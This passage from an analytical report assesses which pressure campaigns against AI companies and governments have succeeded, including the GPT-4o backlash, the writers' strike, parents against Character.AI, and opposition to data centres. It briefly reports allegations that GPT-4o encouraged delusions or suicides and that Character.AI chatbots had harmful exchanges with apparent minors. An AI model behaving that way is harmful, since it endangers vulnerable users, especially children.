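Lobbying probably influenced most of these decisions more than letters did, but their effects are hard to separate because the same companies do both. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Mozilla opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and were among the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter two years later. A politician who hears from these companies expects to hear from them again, but most of the 120 employees who backed SB 1047 had no lobbyists to follow up their statement.

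Letters can still help a lobbyist by giving other people something to cite. According to *Lies and deception*, when OpenAI wrote against SB 1047, it made few arguments about the bill itself but pointed to the opposition of Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress. Anthropic instead told Wiener which parts of the bill it wanted changed, and he could accept those changes without giving up the rest.

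## What have users, workers, parents and residents won?

Anthropic got changes to SB 1047 by asking for specific ones, and users, performers, parents and residents have mostly made specific demands too. They wanted a product brought back, a voice removed, children kept off a service or a building permit refused. The companies and governments they targeted could quickly see how refusing would hurt them, and often agreed. Office workers who asked for a say over AI in their own jobs were much less successful.

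| Campaign | Demand | Outcome | Evidence that pressure caused it | Did it touch the target's central plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, 2025 | Bring back GPT-4o | 3, reversed | Strong | No |
| Scarlett Johansson, 2024 | Stop using the "Sky" voice | 3 | Strong | No |
| Studios and performers, 2025 | Control over characters and likenesses in Sora 2 | 2 | Strong for likenesses, moderate for characters | Slightly |
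| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Limit AI in scriptwriting and ban training on scripts | 2 | Strong | Slightly |
| Parents, 2024–2025 | Keep minors off companion chatbots | 2 | Strong for regulators, moderate for parents | Partly |
| Amazon staff, 2025 | A say over AI use and layoffs | 0 | None needed | No |
| Microsoft staff, 2026 | A say over AI use, and community and climate protections | 0 so far | None needed | No |
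| Residents, 2023–2026 | Stop particular data centres | 0 to 3, depending on the place | Moderate | Single sites only |
| Local ballot measures, November 2026 | Limit or ban data centres | 3 where binding | Strong, because voters decided | Single sites only |
| New York moratorium, 2026 | Halt new data centres | 2 | Moderate | No |
| Residents and politicians, 2026 | Make companies pay for power and protect water | 2 | Moderate | No |

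### Bringing back GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many people had used GPT-4o as a writing partner or for company, and they found its replacement cold. They complained on Reddit and X, and some cancelled their subscriptions. About a day after the launch, Sam Altman said paying users could have GPT-4o back. He later said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw a model that people relied on.

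These users won a full concession faster than almost any formal campaign, though nobody organised their complaints. The evidence that the complaints caused the concession is strong, because Altman publicly answered them and admitted an error. OpenAI also gave up little, since it only had to keep an old model running for a minority of customers. Unlike the people who boycotted ChatGPT over military work in 2026, these users weren't asking OpenAI to give up a contract or defy a government.

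The concession lasted six months. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understated its following, because only paying customers could choose it. By then, families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives' delusions or suicides, and keeping the model had become riskier. Its fans protested again, but failed to reverse the decision. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" of any withdrawal, but users got about two weeks.

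### A voice, some cartoon characters and a strike

OpenAI demonstrated a more conversational version of ChatGPT on 13 May 2024. One of its voices, "Sky", reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. OpenAI stopped using the voice a week later. Johansson then disclosed that in 2023 she had turned down Altman's request to voice the product, and that her lawyers had written to the company twice about Sky. OpenAI said that another actress had recorded Sky and that it had paused the voice out of respect for Johansson.

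That is strong evidence, though the pressure came from one film star with lawyers rather than a public campaign. In 1988 the singer Bette Midler had won the right to sue Ford over an imitation of her voice, so OpenAI faced a real legal risk. It also had four other voices to offer.

Sora 2, the video generator that OpenAI released on 30 September 2025, caused a bigger dispute. Copyright owners had to tell OpenAI if they didn't want their characters in users' videos, and the app soon filled with familiar cartoon figures. On 3 October Altman promised rights holders more control, closer to requiring their permission first. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, didn't publicly demand action until 6 October, so private complaints or the fear of lawsuits probably led to the promise.

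Performers can claim more credit for what they won. OpenAI already required consent from living people, but users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston went to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, in a joint statement with him, the union and talent agencies, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Neither change dealt with the use of films to train models, so the result is a 2. The new rules were also tested only briefly, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora.

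Hollywood's writers had already shown that a union can strengthen a campaign. The Writers Guild of America, which represents about 11,500 writers, went on strike in May 2023. It wanted a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts and on training AI on its members' work. The studios had offered annual meetings to discuss technology, which would have scored a 1.

After a 148-day strike by the Writers Guild of America in 2023, the studios agreed that AI output could not count as a writer's work or as source material. Treating it as source material would have lowered the pay of the writer who adapted it. The studios also agreed not to make writers use AI, and to tell them when material they were given had been generated by it. The guild only kept its right to object later to the use of writers' work to train AI.

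The strike clearly caused this concession. Warner Bros. Discovery alone said that the strikes, which actors had joined in July, would cut its 2023 earnings by $300 million to $500 million. The guild valued its entire new contract at $233 million a year across all the studios. The AI terms were only part of that contract, and they cost the studios little at the time because the studios had few plans to replace writers with AI.

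### Character.AI and the parents

Character.AI's users talk with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families sued too. Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on technology, said in April 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. In September 2025 two advocacy groups reported that adults posing as children had recorded 669 harmful exchanges on Character.AI in 50 hours.

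The company first responded with half-measures, such as warnings, parental reports and a separate model for teenagers. Then on 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November.

In May, a judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before Character.AI's announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company said it was acting after news reports and questions from regulators, which is strong evidence that regulators influenced its decision.

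The parents' influence is harder to separate from the officials', because the parents supplied much of the case that the officials took up. Garcia and other parents had testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, and the senators behind the bill knew their stories. A petition with the same demand, but without a lawsuit, testimony or a child's death behind it, would probably have won only another set of parental controls. The evidence for the parents' influence is moderate.

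This was a bigger concession than the return of an old model, because open-ended chat was Character.AI's main product. But the company said minors made up less than 10% of its users, and adults noticed no difference. Teenagers could still use its characters in more structured stories and videos, so the outcome scores a 2.

### Two letters about AI at work

In November 2025, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published a letter about the company's rush into AI, signed by 1,039 employees who were listed by job title instead of name. According to LeadDev's *Amazon employees demand a voice in AI decisions amid layoff fears* (2025), they asked for working groups of non-managers with real power over whether and how their teams used AI, and over any related layoffs or hiring freezes. They also wanted Amazon to keep its climate promises.

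Amazon conceded nothing. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment* reported that the company's spokesperson rejected the claim that it had dropped its climate goals. When Fortune (2025) asked about AI and job cuts, he pointed to an executive's existing memo on why Amazon was cutting 14,000 corporate jobs. Amazon cut another 16,000 in January 2026.

Microsoft workers circulated a similar letter a year later, signed only "concerned Microsoft workers". They objected to what they called a "speed-at-all-costs" approach to AI (Kerr, 2026, *Joyless and demoralizing*). Kanchwala, in *Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising*, groups their demands under worker input and protections, protections for communities, and not trading away environmental promises. The workers wanted Microsoft to stop tying AI use to rewards or reprimands. They also objected to its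 contracts with ICE and the Israeli military, which earlier petitioners had ended only in part or not at all.

The New York Times reported on the letter on 6 November 2026, eleven days after Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. Satya Nadella's later public remarks were about the buyouts and went against what the workers wanted. He said that not every part of Microsoft had "got the memo" on AI and that people who felt stuck could "vote with your feet", according to *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team* (Arshad, 2026). At a conference on 18 November, he praised a team of 11 developers who direct AI agents to do most of the building.

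Threatening to quit gives employees very little leverage over an employer that is paying people to leave. Microsoft clearly still wanted to keep many of its staff, since it expected fewer than 3,000 to accept its offer and excluded some teams, such as security. But an unhappy employee on an eligible team who resigned would have been doing what Microsoft had just offered to pay them to do.

The Amazon letter also had too few signatories. They would have made up 0.3% of the company's 350,000 corporate employees even if all of them had held corporate jobs, and some worked in warehouses or at Whole Foods. Hollywood's writers asked for similar control over AI in their work, but nearly all of them stopped work at once. The letters also challenged decisions that management considered central, including where to spend tens of billions of dollars. Both letters score 0, though the Microsoft letter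 is only a month old.

### Who counts the blocked data centres?

Residents have had more effect on that spending than staff have. Data centres are warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. People who live near proposed sites worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land.

Most figures on their success come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company. It searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media for contested projects. It also sells detailed reports on the political risks to data centres, so it has some incentive to make those risks look large.

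Data Center Watch's first report covered roughly two years to March 2025 and counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. Its total for 2025 was at least 48 projects worth $156 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its *Q1 2026* report counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months. In the second quarter the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter, from 396 to 833, according to Fortune, but rose only to 843 in the second.

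Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counts a project as blocked if officials refuse a permit or if the developer withdraws in response to local opposition. If the developer later submits a similar plan for a nearby site, the report counts it as a new project and still counts the original as blocked.

One such case, a $14 billion plan in Arizona, makes up more than three-quarters of the $18 billion. The developer, Tract, withdrew the plan in May 2024 after residents objected to the rezoning. Three months later it announced a similar project in the same area, with the mayor's support. Residents got the data centre moved, but the investment wasn't lost. The report warns against crediting opposition alone, since power supply, regulation and market conditions also stop projects.

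A narrower count by Heatmap Pro, a research service on energy projects, found 25 cancellations due to local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024. Bisnow's *Playing Catch-Up* attributes part of the increase to more proposals. The 25 cancelled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. BloombergNEF expects American data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035.

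Bisnow's figures also allow a rough estimate of the effect on the whole industry. In January 2026 opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centres, and about 40% of projects that face sustained opposition get cancelled. If all 99 faced sustained opposition, residents would stop about 40, or about 5% of the total.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data centre capacity, is more dismissive. Over six months, its estimate of the capacity the largest companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its estimate for rented sites changed by less than 5%. It blamed the gloomier figures on analysts who take announcements at face value. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) had reported one of those figures, that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 might be late. It listed power constraints, shortages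 of grid equipment and local opposition as causes.

These findings are compatible because a data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most of the capacity due in 2026 already had its permits when opposition surged. Residents who win a hearing in 2026 mainly affect capacity due in 2027 or later. Local opposition therefore limits where companies build, but so far it has had little effect on how much they build.

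### Why a hearing beats a signature

Local governments decide most permits for data centres. For example, a council or county board usually has to rezone farmland before a developer can build on it. Residents who oppose a data centre therefore only need to persuade a majority of a small board not to approve the project, whereas people who sign a letter to a company need the company to act against its own wishes.

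Residents can also vote board members out. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it the next month. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every councillor who had backed an Amazon data centre. A petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in 2026, but a few hundred angry voters can be a bigger threat to a councillor in a small town.

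Developers know this, and some withdraw their plans before the vote. Headwaters Site Development withdrew a $400 million plan in Virginia just before its hearing in July 2024. DC Blox withdrew another that November, then proposed a building a third of the size, farther from homes and on land that needed no rezoning. The new plan was a real concession to the neighbours, and it also let the company avoid a rezoning vote.

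Officials can still allow a project after a local vote against it. Fort Worth's council approved a project that its zoning commission had voted down. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after the community voted against it, according to Fortune. The developer had sued over the refusal, and the township settled.

The larger limit is that a company has other places to go. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer tries three towns, each with a 40% chance of stopping the project. The chance that all three succeed is

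0.4³ ≈ 6%

Towns increasingly learn from each other, which makes the real odds of defeat higher. In the cost model, a local veto makes disruption nearly certain, but the company gives up only the difference between its favourite site and its next best one. A frontier company asked to stop training a model has no similar alternative.

### Moratoriums and ballots

Residents can close off some of those alternatives by getting rules that cover every project in an area. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists places that acted before anyone had proposed a data centre there:

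- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months.
- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion site in a neighbouring town.
- Independence County, Arkansas, banned new ones through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

These rules also stop a rejected project from moving nearby. They are easy to adopt because no developer has spent money or promised jobs yet.

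In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a large data centre campus was already planned, backed restrictions on future data centres by about two to one. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the vote as the country's first referendum against data centres. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, stopping one that was almost ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*.

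On 3 November, voters favored limits on data center development in 40 of 41 local contests, including five full bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Some of the questions were only advisory (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), which makes those votes closer to petitions. Communities that were already angry were also the most likely to hold a vote, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in the average American town.

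Statewide rules are harder to win. Legislators in 14 states proposed data centre moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing the first. New York imposed the first in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that pauses state environmental permits for up to a year. The order covers data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, except those whose applications were already complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

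The New York Times' *New York Enacts Nation’s First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) reported that the legislature had passed a farther-reaching version, so the order scores a 2. New York was also an easy place to start because it has almost no data centers (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first to*).

### Promises on power and water

Companies have answered the complaints about bills and water more readily than the calls to build less. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover what its data centres cost the grid, to replenish more water than they use and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. In February Anthropic promised to cover any increases its data centres cause in consumers' electricity prices. In March seven companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge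 to pay for the power they need.

President Trump had been pressing the companies before the midterm elections, and he announced Microsoft's changes the day before the company made them. But he was worried about voters' electricity bills, which opponents of data centres had been complaining about for two years. The opponents probably influenced the companies partly through him, much as the marchers in Derry influenced O'Neill through the British government. The evidence is moderate.

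The outcome is a 2, because residents wanted binding guarantees and got voluntary promises. A company can't always keep such a promise alone, since state regulators usually decide how a utility divides its costs among customers. The promises also don't limit construction, and if they persuade a few more councils to approve it, the companies will recover what the promises cost them.

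## Which features separate the campaigns that worked from those that did not?

Residents who opposed a data centre usually had a permit decision to influence, while the staff who wrote to Amazon and Microsoft about AI at work had no similar decision to influence. To help show whether such differences matter, the table below compares 42 campaigns, with successes (outcomes of 2 or 3) listed before failures (0 or 1).

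Each campaign appears under its main demand. The table leaves out hundreds of local decisions on data centres and police facial recognition, disputes fought mainly through lawyers, and two staff letters from October and November 2026 that may still get an answer. The letters in the last column stand for seven features:

- **E, exit threat:** a group the target needed left, stopped work or threatened to do so.
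- **C, cheap and specific demand:** the target could meet it without giving up a main source of income.
- **S, staff:** current or former employees of the companies concerned took part.
- **A, allies:** senior managers, or officials with power over the target, wanted the same thing.
- **I, incident:** a recent event, other than the disputed decision itself, had made the issue urgent.
- **P, press disclosure:** journalists, leaks or published tests had revealed something the target had not made public.
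- **D, decision pending:** a legal, regulatory or permit decision on the issue was due.

| Year | Target | Demand | Source of leverage | Outcome | Evidence | Lasted? | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Cancel Dragonfly | Staff, Congress, rights groups | 3 | Moderate | Yes | S A P |
| 2019 | Google | Remove an ethics adviser | Staff, bad publicity | 3 | Moderate | Yes | C S |
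| 2023 | OpenAI's board | Reinstate Sam Altman | Threat to join Microsoft | 3 | Moderate | Yes | E S A |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Stop threatening leavers' equity | Press reports | 3 | Strong | Yes | C S P |
| 2024 | California's governor | Veto SB 1047 | Companies, investors, members of Congress | 3 | Moderate | Milder law a year later | C A D |
| 2025 | US Senate | Drop the ban on state AI laws | State officials | 3 | Moderate | Yes | C A D |
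| 2025 | OpenAI | Bring back GPT-4o | Users cancelling | 3 | Strong | Reversed | E C |
| 2018 | KAIST | Rule out autonomous weapons | Researchers' boycott | 2 | Moderate | As far as known | E C |
| 2018 | Google | Cancel Maven, ban "warfare technology" | Staff, resignations, press | 2 | Strong | Reversed | E C S P |
| 2018 | Microsoft, IBM, Megvii | Fix biased face analysis | Published tests | 2 | Moderate | Yes | C P |
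| 2018–2020 | Amazon | Stop selling facial recognition to governments | Rights groups, then mass protests | 2 | Moderate | Yes, but narrowed | C S A I P D |
| 2023 | Hollywood studios | Limit AI in scriptwriting | Strike | 2 | Strong | In a contract | E C S |
| 2023 | Governments | Make extinction risk a priority | Famous signatories | 2 | Moderate for Britain | Partly | S A |
| 2024 | Frontier companies | "Right to Warn" protections | Former staff, press | 2 | Weak | As far as known | C S P |
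| 2024 | Sponsor of SB 1047 | Soften the bill | Anthropic's possible support | 2 | Strong | Bill vetoed | C D |
| 2024–2025 | California | Pass a law on catastrophic AI risks | Researchers, unions, staff | 2 | Moderate | Yes | S A D |
| 2024–2025 | Microsoft | End work for the Israeli military | Staff, then the Guardian | 2 | Weak | So far | S I P |
| 2024–2025 | Character.AI | Keep minors off its chatbots | Lawsuits, regulators | 2 | Moderate | So far | A I P D |
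| 2025 | OpenAI | Keep the nonprofit in control | Two attorneys general | 2 | Moderate | So far | S A D |
| 2025 | Google | Explain its safety testing | British parliamentarians | 2 | Weak | Unclear | C A P |
| 2025 | European Commission | Delay the AI Act | Large companies | 2 | Weak | So far | A D |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Bar domestic surveillance | Staff, users leaving | 2 | Strong | So far | E C S I |
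| 2026 | Greg Brockman | Stop funding a super PAC | Staff complaints | 2 | Strong | So far | C S |
| 2026 | White House | Avoid restricting open-weight models | Large companies | 2 | Weak | So far | A D |
| 2026 | New York | Halt new data centres | Voters | 2 | Moderate | For up to a year | C A D |
| 2026 | Data centre companies | Pay for power, protect water | Voters, local permits | 2 | Moderate | Too early to say | C A D |
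| 2015–2017 | UN member states | Ban autonomous weapons | Scientists' reputations | 1 | Weak | – | A |
| 2018 | Microsoft | Cancel an immigration contract | Staff | 1 | Moderate | – | C S I |
| 2018 | Salesforce | Re-examine a border contract | Staff | 1 | Strong | – | C S I |
| 2019 | Clarifai | Explain military work, set limits | A few staff | 1 | Moderate | – | S |
| 2020 | Google | Explain Timnit Gebru's departure | Staff, academics | 1 | Strong | – | C S |
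| 2026 | US government | Develop tools for pacing AI | Staff, executives | 1 | Weak | – | S A I |
| 2018 | Amazon | Stop serving police and immigration suppliers | Staff | 0 | – | – | S I P |
| 2019 | Microsoft | Cancel the HoloLens contract | Staff | 0 | – | – | S |
| 2021–2024 | Google | End Project Nimbus | Staff | 0 | – | – | S I |
| 2023 | AI companies | Pause for six months | Signatures | 0 | – | – | S |
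| 2023–2025 | AI companies | Pause or ban frontier AI | Street protests | 0 | – | – | None |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Promise to stop if rivals do | Hunger strike | 0 | – | – | C |
| 2025 | Governments, AI companies | Ban superintelligence | Signatures | 0 | – | – | None |
| 2025 | Amazon | A say over AI at work | Staff | 0 | – | – | S I |
| 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Refuse the Pentagon's terms together | Staff | 0 | – | – | S I |
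| 2026 | Google | Refuse classified military work | Staff, including directors | 0 | – | – | S A |

### What the successes had in common

| Feature | Successes (of 26) | Successes with strong or moderate evidence (of 21) | Failures (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit threat | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Cheap, specific demand | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| Staff took part | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Allies in management or government | 14 | 11 | 3 |
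| Recent incident | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Press disclosure | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Decision pending | 11 | 9 | 0 |

Threats to leave appeared only in campaigns that worked. Successful campaigns were also much more likely to have allies and to make demands that the target could easily meet. All seven successes with strong evidence involved a specific, easily met demand, and four of those also involved a threat to leave. But targets may reverse concessions made under such threats. The two concessions that were later reversed, Google's weapons pledge and the return of GPT-4o, both followed such threats.

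Staff took part in three-quarters of the failures and only about half of the successes, so their involvement isn't enough by itself. Of the 26 campaigns that staff joined, 15 also had an exit threat, an ally or a press disclosure, and 12 of those succeeded. Only two of the other 11 succeeded, and both made demands that were very easy to meet. One asked for an adviser's removal and the other for an end to Greg Brockman's political donations.

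*State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes how different groups combine in these campaigns. Google workers leaked information about Project Maven to journalists and signed their letter after the stories came out. In the campaign against police facial recognition, research by nonprofits gave employees and investors findings to act on.

Surprisingly, incidents were more common among the failures. One reason is that incidents lead to petitions as well as concessions. The separation of migrant families in 2018 prompted three of the staff petitions in the table, and none succeeded. All four successes that followed an incident also had a press disclosure or an exit threat, compared with one of the seven failures.

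The perfect record for pending decisions is misleading, because each decision has a losing side. Technology companies lobbied for the ban on state AI laws while the Senate was deciding, and lost 99–1. SB 1047's supporters also lost in 2024, and their campaign counts as a success only because a milder law passed a year later.

### Why 42 cases can't support a statistical model

Seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways, so most combinations have no cases. A common rule of thumb for regression is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome per feature, so 16 failures are enough for only one or two features. A standard regression would also give exit threats an infinitely large effect, because no campaign that included an exit threat failed.

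The campaigns also aren't independent of each other. More than a third targeted Google or OpenAI, and both companies learned from earlier disputes.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. In this set, 62% of campaigns succeeded, compared with 25% to 37% in King's boycott studies, which were already limited to boycotts that reached the newspapers. Anyone who codes the features also knows how each dispute ended, and may see leverage in the campaigns that succeeded. Dragonfly is a close call because Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, quit over it (Abdalla, 2025, *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*), and another coder might count that as an exit threat.

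### Three matched pairs

Comparing similar campaigns controls for some of these differences. Google staff opposed both Project Maven and Project Nimbus, but won a concession only on Maven. During the Maven dispute, nine influential engineers also refused to build an "air gap", which would have kept government data on physically separate machines. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) explains that Google needed the feature to compete for secure contracts and didn't want to alienate the nine, though other engineers could have built it. In April 2018, executives held a discussion with some of the people who wrote the Maven petition. In 2024, Google dismissed 28 people the day after the Nimbus sit-ins.

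The contracts also differed. Maven was small and due to expire, while Nimbus was far larger and reportedly barred Google from pulling out over a boycott. Abdalla sees such clauses, along with retaliation, as ways companies adapted to earlier protests. We can't tell from these two campaigns which difference mattered most, because they differed in all these ways at once. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites both campaigns as evidence that AI workers have "political sway", but only Maven supports that claim.

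The 2023 OpenAI staff letter and "Right to Warn" came seven months apart and involved the same company. Boag and colleagues draw on the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, who argues that workers win costly concessions by "creat[ing] a crisis for the employer", usually with the support of a large majority. About 95% of OpenAI's staff created such a crisis by signing the 2023 letter. The 11 current and former employees who signed "Right to Warn" couldn't, because some had already left and the rest were anonymous.

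The 2023 letter had advantages over "Right to Warn" besides its exit threat. Everyone could see within days whether Altman was back, but "Right to Warn" asked for rules that companies would have to follow for years, so they could more easily adopt some and ignore others. Many of OpenAI's leaders also wanted Altman back, while nobody in charge had an obvious reason to want more public criticism.

The 2023 pause letter and *Pacing the Frontier* both responded to fears that AI was advancing too fast. The pause letter asked for an immediate halt, and no company agreed. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed only by employees of frontier companies, asked for the means to slow down. Its milder demand and better-placed signatories helped it win endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the US government did little of what it asked.

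News coverage blurred the difference. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) wrongly reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI's pace. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training "partly in response" to growing concern in the industry. It cited the July letter as a sign of that concern, but also described incidents that had alarmed researchers. The break-in at Hugging Face and three years of progress in AI came between the two letters, so timing may explain their different receptions as much as wording does.

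### Which predictions held?

Three of the eight predictions from research on protest fit the record well. Campaigns tended to succeed when their demands were easy to meet, when participants threatened to leave or withdraw cooperation, and when they had allies. Campaigns that relied on signatures alone did badly. The 2015 weapons letter, the pause letter and the superintelligence statement gathered well over 100,000 signatures between them, but one scored 1 and the other two scored 0. The boycott of KAIST, with 57 participants, scored 2.

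The prediction about half-measures was partly right. Nineteen of the 26 successes met only part of the demand, but only one of those 19 concessions, Google's on Maven, has clearly been reversed. One of the seven full concessions has also clearly been reversed. Many of the concessions are too recent to judge.

The 2023 OpenAI letter showed the value of unity among staff, but nobody has measured whether staff petitions succeed more often when the signatories are hard to replace. The predictions about sustained coverage and about companies that depend on the public are also largely untested, because few of the studies recorded how long coverage lasted and almost every company in the table is famous.

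Early pressure didn't reliably work better. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) reports that in October 2018 Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI, a huge Pentagon cloud contract. Microsoft bid anyway. Google also signed its classified deal in 2026 after its staff had written to oppose it.

### What larger collections of cases add

The Collective Action in Tech archive, built by former tech workers, union organisers and a sociologist, covers far more disputes. FASPE, a professional ethics programme, counted 506 actions in the archive that took place between 1969 and 2022. The archive's creators searched news databases for words such as "petition" or "strike" within 25 words of terms such as "employee", and included only actions by at least two workers. Seven American companies account for 58% of the actions, and most of the sources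 are in English.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found more than 300 worker actions from 2010 to 2020, of which 25 involved AI and ten of those opposed particular contracts. Workers based their demands on three kinds of claim: that a system harmed them, that they should have a say in how others used their work, or that they understood its dangers better than managers did. The study explains why workers protest, not which protests succeed, and one of its cases shows how hard it is to tell whether a protest worked. In 2020, Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with Seattle's police. The company ignored the request but barred police from using its facial recognition the next month, after the national protests over George Floyd's murder.

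Boag and colleagues classified 150 ethics-related actions up to 2021. Almost half (73) were letters or petitions. Only 11 were protest strikes, and none of those involved a majority of a company's workers. They argue that in 2017 and 2018 a vocal 1% to 3% of staff could sometimes win through bad publicity, but that companies then learned to wait it out. In 2019, hundreds of employees of GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and over 700 outside developers failed to end the company's contract with the immigration agency ICE. GitHub had tens of millions of users, so losing those 700 developers would hardly have hurt it.

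This account of companies learning is plausible, but it rests on case studies because the archive doesn't consistently record how campaigns ended. The archive's editors, Collective Action in Tech, reached a similar view. Although the group supports people who write open letters, it wrote during the pandemic that the letters had "generally failed" to win concessions because they didn't threaten profits.

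A petition that fails may still have a later effect. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found in *Unlikely Organizers* that activism over social issues made activism over pay and working conditions more likely at the same company six months to a year later. Employees who protest together build solidarity and come into conflict with managers, and some then organise as workers.

### Campaigns against other technologies

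In *Go Mobilize* and a companion study, Charlie Harrison (charlieh943) looked for precedents outside AI. The companion study covered protests over geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, ozone-destroying chemicals and genetically modified (GM) crops. Harrison estimated that protest raised the chance of Europe's halt on new GM crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 percentage points, and the chance of Germany's exit from nuclear power by 10 to 30.

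These are informed guesses. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only a few hours on each of the other cases, and had also taken part in AI protests. Harrison agreed with a reader who objected that hindsight makes past restraint look easier than it was.

GM campaigners had powerful political allies, which AI campaigners mostly lack. Green parties were in government in Germany and France, and national governments could block new crops themselves. Harrison found few politicians with similar power who wanted an AI pause. One geoengineering case resembles KAIST. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people, wrote an open letter against a planned Harvard balloon test, and the university's advisory committee suspended the test about a month later. Universities may be easier to influence than companies with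 billions invested.

Harrison thought "trigger events" mattered greatly, even when they weren't disasters. Europeans turned against GM crops after an outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved GM food. The AI cases suggest that an incident helps most when campaigners already have an organised coalition and someone with the power to act on their demand.

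### Letters as common knowledge

The cost model, in which a target weighs its own losses, leaves out what people believe about each other. Ten employees may all oppose a project, but if each is willing to object only alongside five others and thinks the rest approve, nobody will object. Each could learn from a private survey that the others also oppose the project, without learning that everyone else knows it too. A public letter shows them both, which makes their opposition common knowledge.

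Companies face a similar problem. Suppose a company gains G if all its rivals slow down with it and loses L if it slows down alone. It should slow down only if

s × G > (1 − s) × L

where s is the chance that its rivals will join in. If slowing down alone costs four times as much as slowing down together gains, s must exceed 80%. A staff letter might raise an executive's estimate from 20% to 50%, which is a large change in opinion but leads to no change in policy.

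In December 2016, after Donald Trump said he would create a database of Muslims, 2,843 tech workers pledged not to help build one. Before the pledge, Twitter was the only large technology company that had publicly refused. Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and others then did the same, and Boag and colleagues argue that each statement made the next one easier. But the companies gave up almost nothing by refusing, because the government had not offered anyone a contract. In 2026 the Pentagon did have contracts to offer, and TechRadar reported that Google and OpenAI were negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

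Knowing that rivals share a concern can still help companies draft an agreement. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, John Schulman said he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate "even before" the US government gets involved.

### How job applicants can influence rival companies

Amodei says rival companies take more interest in a safety practice once recruits explain that it led them to choose Anthropic. This is part of what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that the effect is strongest when the industry leader sets the example.

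Turning down a job offer and saying why combines Hirschman's exit and voice at unusually low risk, because the applicant already has another job, whereas an employee who complains may lose theirs. The company also knows the threat is real because it has just lost someone it wanted to hire. Boag and colleagues likewise saw recruitment as a largely unexplored source of leverage, and suggested publishing scorecards of how companies respond to employees' requests.

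In his account, Amodei doesn't name any practice that was copied or any rival that copied it. Dated records of job offers, refusals and policy changes would be a better test. Pressure from applicants could also work against safety, since those who want higher pay or fewer restrictions can explain their choices too.

### Is staff leverage shrinking?

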